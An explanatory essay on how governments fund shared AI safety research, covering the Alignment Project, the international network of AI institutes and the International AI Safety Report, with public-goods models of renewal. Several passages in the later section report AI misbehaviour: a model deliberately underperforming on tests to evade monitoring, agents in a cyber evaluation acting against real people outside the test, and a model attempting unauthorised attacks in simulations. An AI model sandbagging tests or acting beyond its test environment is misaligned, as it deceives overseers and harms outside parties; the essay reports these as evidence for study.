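# Whether governments keep paying for shared AI safety research when they cannot see the results

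## Who pays for shared AI safety research now

Shared AI safety research is work that several governments pay for together or carry out side by side to make advanced AI systems safe or to test how safe they are. Most of it concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models and sell them for programming, writing, research and other uses. Governments began to coordinate on the risks in November 2023, when Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Since then they have set up public testing bodies, linked ten of them in a network, commissioned a regular scientific assessment and started an international fund for research.

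The governments that pay for this work often cannot see what they are getting. Much of the testing is confidential, basic research may take years to produce a method that anyone uses, and success may mean that an accident never happens. Most public spending has this problem to some degree, but it is unusually severe here. The arrangements are also so new that few have reached the end of a funding period.

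### Basic terms

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. For example, it might measure whether a model gives a malicious user real help with a cyberattack. The results inform decisions about release. Companies and regulators also often use them to define risk thresholds, which call for some action when a model crosses them, according to *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries.

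A national AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI or funds research on its safety. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025, does both. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to its website, it researches the capabilities and effects of advanced AI, tests safeguards, and tries to influence developers and other governments.

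A pooled fund combines money from several funders and spends it on grants or work. For example, five ministries might each put £1 million into one account, from which one board awards grants. An assessed contribution is a payment that a state must make as a member of a body, set by an agreed scale, such as dues to the United Nations regular budget. A voluntary contribution is a payment that a state decides on each time and may stop, such as the $1 million that BetaKit reported in *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*.

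Core funding is money that the recipient may spend on any of its agreed work, such as a general grant that an institute can put into salaries, computers or travel. Earmarked funding is money that the funder restricts to a named project, theme or country, as Britain does when it signs a contract for one edition of one report. An in-kind contribution is staff, equipment, computing time or model access given instead of cash. The usual example in AI research is free credits on a company's cloud computers.

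Whether a body's funding is assessed or voluntary matters most for its survival. A state that stops paying assessed dues breaks an obligation and has to explain itself, while voluntary funding lapses unless someone renews it. None of the three international AI arrangements described here appears to have assessed contributions.

### The Alignment Project

Alignment research asks how to build AI systems that do what people intend, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human control. AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million to fund such research. The British government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025) lists the first funders. The public funders were AISI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and two British state research funders, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the Advanced Research and Invention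 Agency (ARIA). The companies were Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. The rest were the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) and several philanthropic or investment funders, including Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures.

Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million, AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud credits, and private investors were ready to put venture capital into companies working on alignment. These forms of support are too different to add up easily. Grants pay for people, while the credits pay only for time on AWS's own machines and probably cost AWS less than their face value. Venture capital buys a stake, and investors hope to get their money back, so it is hardly a contribution to shared research. It was not clear from the launch announcement whether the £15 million included the credits.

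By 20 February 2026 the total had passed £27 million. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, AISI reported £12 million of additional funding and six new partners: OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, and three private funders (the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy). OpenAI, whose products the research is about, supplied £5.6 million, close to half of the new money and about a fifth of the total. Australia was the only new government, and neither AISI nor the ministry said how much it contributed. The growth from £15 million to £27 million is therefore weak evidence that governments were increasing their funding.

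The route the money takes affects who controls it. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and scored each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the strength of the team. It shortlisted 101, and its staff worked with those applicants on their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sixty projects won grants. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reports in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that they are in eight countries. A total of £27 million would average £450,000 per project.

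Renaissance Philanthropy administers OpenAI's $7.5 million grant, while AISI chooses the projects through its existing process, as Business Today reported in *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI said that its money would not influence the selection and would only let AISI support more of the projects it had already vetted. The AWS credits also bypass any common account, going to researchers as computing time. The Alignment Project's funders therefore share a selection process but only loosely pool their money. This arrangement appeals to funders because each can keep its own channel and paperwork. It also lets one funder leave without anyone having to divide a joint budget.

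The projects may prove valuable, but very little of the work is likely to give a minister results to cite at the next budget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome is easier to predict mathematically, with the distant aim of making models easier to steer. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board.

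### The International Network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Each member runs and pays for its own institute or office, and these bodies compare methods through the Network.

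British and American government publications about the Network mention no common budget, membership fee or paid secretariat. Each member seems to cover its own costs. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), hosted the meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain took on the role of coordinator. Two months later the Network published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluations, in which software runs the tests and scores the answers. The ten members each paid for their own work on such a document, mostly in staff time, so every contribution is in kind in the terms used above.

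The name change came out of the San Diego meeting. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), the British government attributed it to the Network's evolving priorities and the need for measurement science to keep up with the technology. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, called trust the basis for progress. Adam Beaumont, then AISI's interim director, argued that companies develop and deploy these systems globally, so evaluation must be global too. The United States describes its aims differently. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives the purpose of American participation as practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values,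 and counter authoritarian influence".

The same ten members appear in accounts of the Network from before and after it dropped the word "safety", so the membership gives no sign that interest has cooled. The statements suggest that governments can take part in the same work for reasons that barely overlap, and that each can describe it at home in whatever way is most popular. That flexibility probably helps to hold the Network together. But there is no fee, so ten members staying for two years is weak evidence of their willingness to pay.

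### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report synthesizes the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries and how to reduce them. Thirty nations agreed on the idea at Bletchley Park, and Britain commissioned Bengio to chair the Report. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Governments nominate experts to a panel that advises the chair, but the writers have full discretion over the text. The Report makes no policy recommendations.

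Many governments back the Report, but only Britain pays for it, judging by published contracts. Britain has bought the work from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal with which Bengio has long been associated. The first contract, worth £200,000, covers the first edition and its interim version, according to *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a procurement notice from the joint commercial office of the energy and science ministries. The price rose to £720,000 for the second edition. In *International Resource* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said it was buying the services of an organisation able to find, hire and pay specialist writers, designers, proofreaders and others. It held no competition because, it said, the writers had to answer to Bengio as chair and only his institute could arrange that. The department then set the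 dates as 3 June 2025 to 31 March 2026. A further £62,820 went on translation, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the British government's register of contracts.

The three contracts total £982,820, a small sum for a document with this much diplomatic weight. That figure excludes the cost of the secretariat, which AISI has housed from the start. The second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists nine secretariat staff from AISI and five from Mila. Other governments contribute their nominees' time. Canada may support the Report indirectly through whatever public money Mila receives, but no direct payment by another state is known.

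Britain agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat until they settled on a suitable long-term international home, according to the government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. It was still the host a year later. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release from the Report's publicists on PR Newswire, again named Britain as the commissioning government and AISI as the seat of the secretariat.

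The number of countries backing the Report fell by only one between its first and second editions, although differences in how sources count governments can make the decline look larger. Song and colleagues describe the first edition as backed by 33 governments, but that figure includes 30 countries plus the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich economies. The second edition's panel list names 29 countries and the same three organisations. The United States was among the original 30 but is not on the new list, which would explain the whole difference if no other country joined or left. Its absence is a real political change, but it does not show a cut in funding, because both figures are counts of panel nominations rather than payments.

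### National budgets

Governments spend much more on their own institutes. *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion column in Mint, reports that AISI received £240 million from the British government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, compared with $10 million for its American equivalent. The two British figures are consistent if the £240 million covers between three and four years, but all these figures deserve some caution because they come from a column rather than a budget document. Britain has since announced a £120 million increase for AISI, according to The Straits Times article *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (October 2026). Comparable figures for the Network's other eight members are harder to find.

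On these rough figures, the Alignment Project's funders had together put up the equivalent of about five months of AISI's budget by February 2026. OpenAI's $7.5 million pledge equals about three quarters of what the American body gets in a year.

Some national spending pays for research that other countries can use. AISI's Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers grants of £50,000 to £200,000 to researchers at universities and non-profits in Britain and abroad. According to *Grants*, AISI pays researchers monthly in arrears, once they have reported on agreed milestones, and holds regular progress meetings. Britain alone funds the scheme, and anyone may benefit from what the researchers publish.

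The table sets the known payments side by side, with government money for shared work first, then private money, then national budgets.

| Payer and purpose | Type of money | Sum | Period | Form of payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, UKRI and ARIA, for the Alignment Project | Government, shared work | Shares not stated | From July 2025 | Funding; AISI also gives staff time |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, for the Alignment Project | Government, shared work | $1 million (probably Canadian) | Founding partner, July 2025 | Voluntary contribution |
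| Australian AI Safety Institute, for the Alignment Project | Government, shared work | Not stated | Joined by February 2026 | Voluntary contribution |
| UK science ministry, for the first Safety Report | Government, shared work | £200,000 | Contract of August 2024 | Earmarked contract with Mila |
| UK science ministry, for the second Safety Report | Government, shared work | £720,000 | June 2025 to March 2026 | Earmarked contract with Mila |
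| UK science ministry, for translating the second Safety Report | Government, shared work | £62,820 | September 2025 to February 2026 | Earmarked service contract |
| Other governments, for the Safety Report | Government, shared work | No payment documented | Each edition | In kind: nominated experts |
| Ten members, for the Network | Government, shared work | No common budget documented | From November 2024 | In kind: staff time, hosting |
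| OpenAI, for the Alignment Project | Company | £5.6 million ($7.5 million) | Announced February 2026 | Grant through Renaissance Philanthropy |
| AWS, for the Alignment Project | Company | Up to £5 million | From July 2025 | In kind: cloud credits |
| Anthropic and Microsoft, for the Alignment Project | Company | Not stated | From July 2025 and February 2026 | Not stated |
| CIFAR, philanthropies and investors, for the Alignment Project | Non-profit and private | Not stated | From July 2025 or February 2026 | Grants and venture capital |
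| United Kingdom, for AISI | National budget | £240 million in 2025; about £66 million a year | Several years | Institute's own budget |
| United States, for CAISI | National budget | $10 million a year | Yearly | Institute's own budget |

### Renewals so far

The Alignment Project should have provided an early test of whether governments keep paying. When the ministry announced the first grants in February 2026, it promised a second round that summer, and in March AISI still expected applications to reopen then, according to *Our priority research areas*. By August, AISI was telling applicants on the front page of *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run other academic grant programmes. It gave no reason for the change.

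In February the ministry described the £27 million as available for research, but in August AISI said over £27 million had already been awarded in the first round. If the August wording is exact, the first round used all the money and a second one needed new pledges. Perhaps the funders declined to make them, perhaps AISI never asked and preferred to run its own schemes, or perhaps its staff were busy with 60 new projects. The public record doesn't show which. The second round had not opened by August, six months after a minister announced it, and AISI no longer expected one that year.

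The Safety Report is the only documented case of a government paying again for shared work, and paying more. Britain's first contract with Mila was worth £200,000 and its second £720,000. The notice for the first contract hardly describes the work, so the increase may reflect a wider task as much as a stronger commitment. The second contract expired on 31 March 2026, and no successor is known. There is no record that Canada or Australia has renewed, raised or ended its contribution to the Alignment Project, which is unsurprising because the fund is little more than a year old.

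Governments have made many first pledges but almost no renewal decisions. A first pledge is easier to make, because it comes with the publicity of a summit or launch and there are no results yet to judge it against. A renewal decision comes at the end of a funding period, when a government chooses whether to pay again, pay more, pay less or stop. By then the publicity has faded, more programmes are competing for the money, and the person deciding may belong to a different party from the one who made the pledge. The question is whether governments will keep paying for shared AI safety research over several budgets when they still cannot see most of what they have bought.

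## Why a government pays for research that others can use for free

Any government can read the International AI Safety Report, although only Britain appears to pay for it. Governments that give nothing to the Alignment Project will also be able to use much of the research it funds as easily as those that contribute, because any state can use a method for keeping an AI system under control once researchers publish it. Every finance ministry therefore has a reason to let another country pay, even if it has no doubts about the research.

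### The public-good problem

Economists call something a public good if it is impractical to exclude people who don't pay for it and if one more user leaves about as much for everyone else. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) applied the idea to international organisations, with states in the place of citizens. Its main case was NATO, the Western military alliance, whose forces deter attacks on every member.

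An ally pays the full cost of any forces it adds but gets only part of the benefit. It stops adding them when the next unit is worth less to it than the unit costs, however much that unit would be worth to the others. The alliance as a whole would do best to keep adding forces until the value of one more unit to all the members combined equals its cost. Allies that each follow their own interest stop well before that point, so the alliance has too little defence by its members' own standards.

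The burden also falls unevenly. Olson and Zeckhauser imagine two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, where the big one values defence more. Big Atlantis buys as much defence as it wants for itself, which is already more than Little Atlantis would have bought alone, so Little Atlantis buys nothing. The result is less extreme when the model accounts for the money each country has already given up, but the country that values defence more still pays more than its share of the benefits.

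Their data fit this fairly well. Among 14 NATO members in 1964, larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their output on defence (a rank correlation of 0.49). The United States spent 9.0% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Among 97 members of the United Nations in 1961, larger economies tended to pay more relative to their assessed contributions, sometimes exceeding them (a correlation of 0.40), even though members in arrears risked losing prestige and some of their rights. These are moderate correlations from single years, and 14 countries is a small sample.

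The theory is less helpful for predicting which countries will pay most for AI safety. Based on size alone, the United States should spend the most, yet Britain's institute appears to have a far larger budget. Olson and Zeckhauser also expect a country that worries more about the common danger to pay more than its share, and Britain may be such a country. But if the only evidence that Britain worries more is that it spends more, the theory can explain almost any pattern of spending. Its prediction that total spending will be too low is more useful.

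Companies can't be relied on to make up the difference, because they have a similar problem. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that the frontier AI industry does too little safety research because the costs are fixed and upfront, while much of the benefit spills over to others. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, recommends compulsory insurance, but the argument about spillovers doesn't depend on that remedy.

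### What the payer keeps

A small state may still pay for something shared if it also gets something for itself, as Portugal probably did. Portugal had the second-smallest economy of the 14 NATO members but spent 7.7% of it on defence, a larger share than any ally except the United States. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, and Olson and Zeckhauser point out that troops raised for such a purpose can strengthen the alliance too.

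When one activity produces both a public and a private good, economists call the result a joint product, or an impure public good. In the model of a pure public good, a state normally spends less when others spend more, because their spending already provides some of what it wanted. Cornes and Sandler (1994), in *The Comparative Static Properties of the Impure Public Good Model*, show that with a joint product it may spend more instead. For example, a government might find its own trained evaluators more valuable once ten institutes use the same methods, and so train more of them.

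Olson and Zeckhauser conclude that some disagreement among allies can be good for an alliance, because governments with their own fears and ambitions expect more private benefits and so have more reasons to spend. On this view, it helps the International Network that Britain and the United States want different things from it. But members whose aims diverge too far will stop coordinating at all.

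The mix of public and private benefits varies widely across AI safety work. Everyone can use a published paper, the Safety Report or the Network's list of agreed practices for automated evaluations. Members can keep unpublished test results, early drafts and frank conversations between institutes to themselves. Some benefits go only to the government that pays, including experience for its staff, a say in which questions researchers study, prestige, and any grants that return to its own universities.

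A benefit restricted to members is a good reason to pay if membership depends on payment. Membership in the Network doesn't appear to depend on it, so a member that cut its institute's budget would keep its seat. A stricter network could charge for access, but that would reduce safety. A dangerous system could come from a developer in any country, so members would want every developer to have the best safeguards available. Keeping a safety method secret to make membership attractive would defeat much of the purpose of developing it.

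### Best efforts and weakest links

How much one state's money matters also depends on how separate efforts combine, which economists call the technology of public supply. *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (Sandler, 1993) includes it in a survey of extensions to the alliance model. The economist Scott Barrett uses a similar idea to sort global public goods. Some need a single best effort. If one country deflects an asteroid, everyone is safe, and a second mission adds nothing. Others need everyone's effort. The eradication of smallpox, for example, could have failed if the virus had kept circulating in one country. For a third group, such as cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, contributions simply add up.

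Inventing a safety method is closest to a "best effort" public good, because one team's success can serve the whole world. If a single rich state values the method enough, it will fund the work alone and the others don't have to contribute. But nobody knows beforehand which team will succeed, so the Alignment Project had good reason to fund 60 projects instead of one. Each extra project raises the chance of success somewhat, so contributions add up, though later projects probably add less than earlier ones.

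A safety method works fully only if every developer uses it, because one that skips the safeguards can cause the harm the others tried to prevent. The same is partly true of testing, since carefully testing a model in one country does not make an untested model elsewhere safe. Research spending therefore provides little protection unless the results reach those least likely to have paid for them.

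How easily a partner can leave depends on how much the work relies on its contribution. A small funder can withdraw from best-effort research without doing much visible damage, and its minister can truthfully say that the work will continue. If the largest funder withdraws, the work may stop. In a scheme that needs everyone, such as common testing of every frontier model, each departure leaves a visible gap, so the remaining states have more reason to pressure the one that leaves or to pay its costs.

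### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Ten equal states each decide whether to spend one unit of money on a shared research programme. If the programme is good, each unit spent produces a benefit of 0.3 for each of the ten states. If it is bad, there is no shared benefit. Either way, a state that pays also gets a benefit of 0.8 for itself, in trained staff, contacts and prestige. Let p be the probability that a state assigns to the programme being good.

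The state expects to get back 0.8 + 0.3p. It pays if that is more than the cost of 1, which requires p to be above two thirds. Neither part of the return would cover the cost alone, because the private benefit is 0.8 and the state's share of the public benefit is at most 0.3.

One unit is worth 0.8 + 3p to the ten states as a group, so together they should want it whenever p is above about 0.07. For any p between 0.07 and 0.67, all ten would be better off if each paid, but none of them does. A lot of early-stage research would probably fall within this range.

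Sharing the cost of every unit would close the gap. If the ten states split both the cost and the private benefit equally, each pays 0.1 per unit and expects 0.08 + 0.3p in return. Each then wants the programme whenever p is above 0.07, as the group does. Olson and Zeckhauser recommend such arrangements, and NATO had one for its common depots and pipelines, in which each ally paid a negotiated percentage of the cost of any addition. Here the pattern of burdens reversed, and the smaller economies tended to pay a larger share of their income (a correlation of −0.54). Cost sharing may not explain all of the reversal, because the depots and pipelines were in continental Europe, became the property of the host countries and earned them foreign currency.

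### Renewal when results are hard to see

After paying once, a state will revise p, its estimate of the probability that the programme is good, based on what it sees. Suppose p starts at 0.7, just high enough for the state to pay. A good programme shows a visible result in 60% of funding periods, and a bad one does so in 20%, perhaps through luck or good publicity. The new value of p comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

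The chance that the programme is good and showed no visible result in a period is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the chance that it is bad and showed none is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. After such a period, the probability p that the programme is good therefore falls from 0.7 to 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.24), or about 0.54. This is below the threshold of 0.67, so the state stops paying.

The state has reasoned correctly, but the rule is harsh on good programmes. A good programme has no visible result in 40% of periods, so 40% of good programmes lose their funding at the first renewal. A visible result in the first period raises p to 0.875, and the programme can then survive one empty period (p falls to 0.78) but not two in a row (0.64). By the end of the third period, about half of good programmes and 93% of bad ones have lost their funding.

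In this model, the payer's patience depends heavily on the private benefit, meaning what the payer gets for itself. The table varies only that benefit.

| Private benefit per unit spent | Lowest p at which the state pays | What happens if no result ever appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | None; even certainty is not enough | The state never pays |
| 0.8 | Just above 0.67 | It stops after one period |
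| 0.9 | Just above 0.33 | It stops after three periods |
| 1.0 | Anything above zero | It never stops |

An increase from 0.8 to 0.9 triples the time a state will wait for results. The manager of a shared programme who can't speed up the research could therefore still improve its chances of renewal by training the funders' staff or giving them earlier access to the work. In the bottom row, however, a state that gets its money back in private benefits will keep paying for a programme it has come to think is almost certainly bad.

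Now suppose neither a good nor a bad programme can ever show a result, for instance because all the findings are confidential. An empty period is then equally likely in both cases, so the state learns nothing from it. The state's p stays at 0.7, and it keeps paying for as long as the programme lasts. Complete secrecy prevents a good programme from losing its funding after an unlucky period, but support then depends entirely on trust, and nobody ever finds out that a bad programme is bad. At p = 0.7 the state expects only 1.01 back for each unit it spends, so a small fall in trust or in the private benefit would end its support.

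Many of these assumptions are too simple. The states don't react to one another, whereas a real government might leave because a neighbour left. Each state judges the programme only by its average return, so the example leaves out governments that would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe. Each state also ignores what it would learn by waiting another period and the cost of rehiring a team it has dismissed, both of which are reasons to continue for longer. Programmes are either good or bad, although most research falls somewhere in between. Finally, the example assumes that a single decision-maker sets the budget and remembers the evidence, which often isn't true of real governments.

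### Experiments with an informed leader

The ten states in the example know equally little. In practice, one funder may know much more about the programme than the rest, and its willingness to pay could be evidence to them that the programme is valuable. *The informational value of sequential fundraising* (Vesterlund, 2002) studies this possibility in a theoretical model where a charity is equally likely to be valuable or worthless. The first of two donors can pay to find out which it is, and the fundraiser can announce the first donor's gift before the second decides.

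If information about a charity's quality is cheap enough, there is an outcome in which the first donor buys it and gives a large sum if the charity turns out to be valuable. A donor who has investigated nothing would also like others to give more and might try to look well informed, so the informed donor gives too much for imitation to be worthwhile. The second donor gives somewhat less because the first has given so much, but a good charity still raises more than it would have if everyone had known its quality from the start.

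*Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2007) tested a simpler version with 192 students at the University of Nottingham. The students played 18 rounds in changing, anonymous pairs, each with a leader and a follower. Each player could take 40 pence for herself or contribute. A contribution paid both players the same amount, either 0, 30 or 60 pence with equal probability. The leader always knew the amount, and in half of the sessions the follower knew it too. In half of those sessions, and in half of the others, the follower saw the leader's choice before making his own.

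At the middle value, 30 pence, a player who contributes gives up 40 pence to get 30, so selfish players refuse, even though each contribution would earn the pair a net 20 pence. A follower who doesn't know the value expects 30 pence on average, so he should refuse too. But if he sees a leader contribute, he can infer that the value is probably 30 or 60 pence. His expected return is then 45 pence, so he should copy her. A leader who foresees this has a reason to contribute when the value is 30 pence, because the two contributions together pay her 60 pence instead of the 40 she would have kept.

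The students behaved much like this. The comparison below gives the average number of contributions per session, out of a possible 216, and the share of leaders who contributed when the value was 30 pence.

| What the follower knew | Contributions, leader's choice hidden | Contributions, leader's choice visible | Leaders contributing at 30 pence, hidden | Leaders contributing at 30 pence, visible |
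|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the three possible values | 76.75 | 117.25 | 15% | 75% |
| The actual value | 86.50 | 80.75 | 16% | 27% |

When followers didn't know the value, they copied 81% of contributions and 92% of refusals, and total contributions were about 50% higher if they could see the leader's choice. When followers knew the value, seeing her choice made no significant difference to the total. At a value of 30 pence, a third of these followers contributed after the leader had contributed and none did after she had refused, but too few returned the favour to make leading profitable. The comparison is good evidence that the leader's example worked mainly by giving followers information, and much less through politeness or a sense of fairness.

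In a companion paper, *After you*, Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2005) let each pair vote on whether the follower would see the leader's choice. The choice became visible only if both agreed, which happened in 81% of the 432 votes. Followers voted to see it 99% of the time, while leaders voted to hide it 18% of the time. Pairs that agreed contributed more than twice as much as those that didn't, although some of that difference probably comes from the type of player who votes for secrecy. The two papers share part of their data, so they are not independent confirmations.

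Other experiments have found the opposite. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (2009) describes a two-person game in which contributing in turn produced a lower total than contributing at the same time. In theory, the person who goes first can give little and leave the second to make up the shortfall. Some second movers instead punished a low first contribution by giving less than was in their own interest, which led first movers to give more than they otherwise would have. An early contribution to a shared fund can therefore help or hurt, because a leader who knows something valuable may draw others in, but one who merely goes first may be trying to pay less.

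### Whether AISI can be that leader

AISI looks like a natural informed leader. It has far more money than its American counterpart, tests models itself, and chose the Alignment Project's grants. Canada's and Australia's institutes can't easily repeat all that work, so it may be reasonable for them to treat Britain's continued spending as a sign that the research is good.

The signal is probably weaker than in the experiment, however. The students in each pair got the same return from a contribution, whereas AISI gets much more staff, influence and international standing than its partners do from the programme it runs. In the worked example, a leader with a private benefit of 0.8 pays only if its own p is above 0.67, so the others learn something from its payment. A leader with a private benefit of 1.0 pays at almost any p, so they learn almost nothing.

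OpenAI, a large contributor to the Alignment Project, presents the same difficulty more acutely. It knows more about its own models than any government does, but a company under public pressure over safety has good reasons to fund such research whether or not it expects much from the results.

The size of the leader's payment also matters, because in Vesterlund's model the second donor judges the charity by how much the first one gave. Partner governments may know how much of the Alignment Project's money came from AISI, but a parliament or a prospective new member can't tell from the public record whether Britain's commitment was serious or token.

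Another difference is that the students learned the true value at the end of every round, so a follower could find out whether copying leaders was generally wise. Funders of safety research may never get this feedback. Its absence may not matter much at the start, because 69% of followers who saw a contribution in the first round copied it, before they had any experience. But these experiments can't show whether people would keep copying for years without ever learning if they had been right.

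Potters and colleagues also note that with several leaders, each would prefer that another contribute first and convince everyone else. The Alignment Project has largely avoided this problem because Britain started early. But if Britain stepped back, it isn't clear that Canada or Australia would want to take its place.

A leader that stops paying also sends a signal, perhaps a stronger one. If even a state with large private benefits gives up on a programme, its partners may conclude that the programme is bad. In the laboratory, students copied refusals more reliably than contributions, and a refusal nearly always meant that the leader knew the return was low. The missing second round of the Alignment Project is much harder to interpret, and unless AISI has explained the reason privately, its partners have to guess it.

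## What funders can see of safety research and model testing

Partner governments look for clues in AISI's spending because they see so little of its work. Secrecy is only part of the reason, because even a government that could read every file at AISI would find it hard to tell how much its money had improved safety.

### Credence goods

*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), by the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni, introduced the idea of a credence good, something whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. The paper's example is the removal of an appendix. Unlike a diner, who can judge a restaurant after one meal, the patient may never know whether the operation was necessary, because life afterwards is much the same whether the organ was diseased or healthy.

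Darby and Karni mainly studied sellers who diagnose a problem and also charge for fixing it, such as car mechanics. These sellers have a reason to overstate the problem, and customers can't easily catch them. AISI is in a similar position, since it advises ministers on how dangerous AI models are and its budget depends partly on what it tells them. There is no sign that AISI exaggerates the danger, but a finance ministry would struggle to check if it suspected so. A car owner can get a second opinion from another garage, but second opinions on the most capable models are scarce because few organisations get to test them before release.

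A low score on a dangerous task may mean that a model lacks the ability or that it is hiding it, and testers may not be able to tell which. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when the company pushed its GPT-6 Astra model to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly in tests without detection. The second edition of the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists as an urgent research priority tests that still work when a model recognises them, so testers don't yet have a good solution.

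Model testing isn't a pure credence good, because funders can sometimes learn later that a warning was sound. For example, AISI might warn that a model can break into poorly defended networks, and criminals might later use similar models to do it. But funders would then get their confirmation from the kind of attack that the testing was meant to help prevent.

### Five reasons funders see so little

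When a programme prevents harm, there is no event for funders to observe. In October 2026 Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find and address more than a thousand vulnerabilities in public systems. The average fix now took eight days instead of 50, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. These figures are useful to a minister, but they measure repairs rather than prevented harm. Nobody knows which of the flaws an attacker would have found, or how much damage the attack would have done.

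Testing failures, by contrast, are easy to see. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. The exercise covered seven models and 122 runs. AISI argued, fairly, that it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour before more capable models are in wide use, but the public still saw an accident at a safety institute. AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing only around the start of October.

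Similarly, if a government acts on a warning and no attack follows, the warning may look like a false alarm. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards. He also points to experiments in which groups can pay to avert a shared disaster. Players who, like funders of AI safety, don't know how much is enough tend to stop contributing, even when they understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate.

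A second cause is delay. AISI has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. In 2024 the best models could still barely complete beginner-level tasks, and none could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, one succeeded 73% of the time. Much of the early money bought a baseline whose value became clear only once models improved. Alignment research is slower still, because a new training method has to work in theory, then on small models, then inside a company's product. A one-to-three-year budget will often end before any of this happens.

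Pooling also makes it hard to show that a given result came from a given funder's money. Canada's $1 million for the Alignment Project is worth roughly £0.5 million if the dollars are Canadian, which is about 2% of the fund and slightly more than the average grant. Canada could claim a small share in all 60 projects, but has no particular project to show its parliament.

It is even harder to say what would have been missing without Canada's money. If AISI ranks applications and funds them in order until the money runs out, it would have dropped the lowest-ranked project that it funded. Only AISI would know which project that was, and it would have little reason to tell Canada. It is also hard to assign credit for a single piece of work. AISI built its newest cyber test with the American company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency,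 helped to review the design, so all three can claim credit for the result.

The fourth cause is confidentiality. AISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It has no legal power to demand access and relies on goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Unreleased models are among a company's most valuable secrets, so companies have good reason to restrict what testers pass on. When Narayan announced in October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, he named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but not all the others, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express). So people outside government don't have a complete list of the models being tested, let alone the results.

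An institute that depends on goodwill might also soften unwelcome findings. AISI's record is some evidence against this, since in September 2026 it published its finding that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. But nobody outside AISI can compare what it publishes with what it holds back.

Finally, some findings are too dangerous to publish. An account of how a model broke into a network, or got round a safeguard against biological weapons, could help someone to repeat it. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a 2026 post for the International Network in which Canada's institute argued for "selective disclosure". Evaluators would be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear test data, and tricks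 for defeating safeguards. This is partly to prevent misuse and partly because published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well without having the ability that the test is supposed to measure.

The Network's members agreed in February 2026 that evaluators should report enough for others to repeat their work, but they have not settled what evaluators should withhold, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For the most dangerous abilities, reporting enough to repeat a test conflicts directly with the need to withhold details.

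Governments can negotiate over some of these obstacles, for instance by asking for earlier briefings or to have their name on a particular grant, but no agreement will let them see an attack that was prevented.

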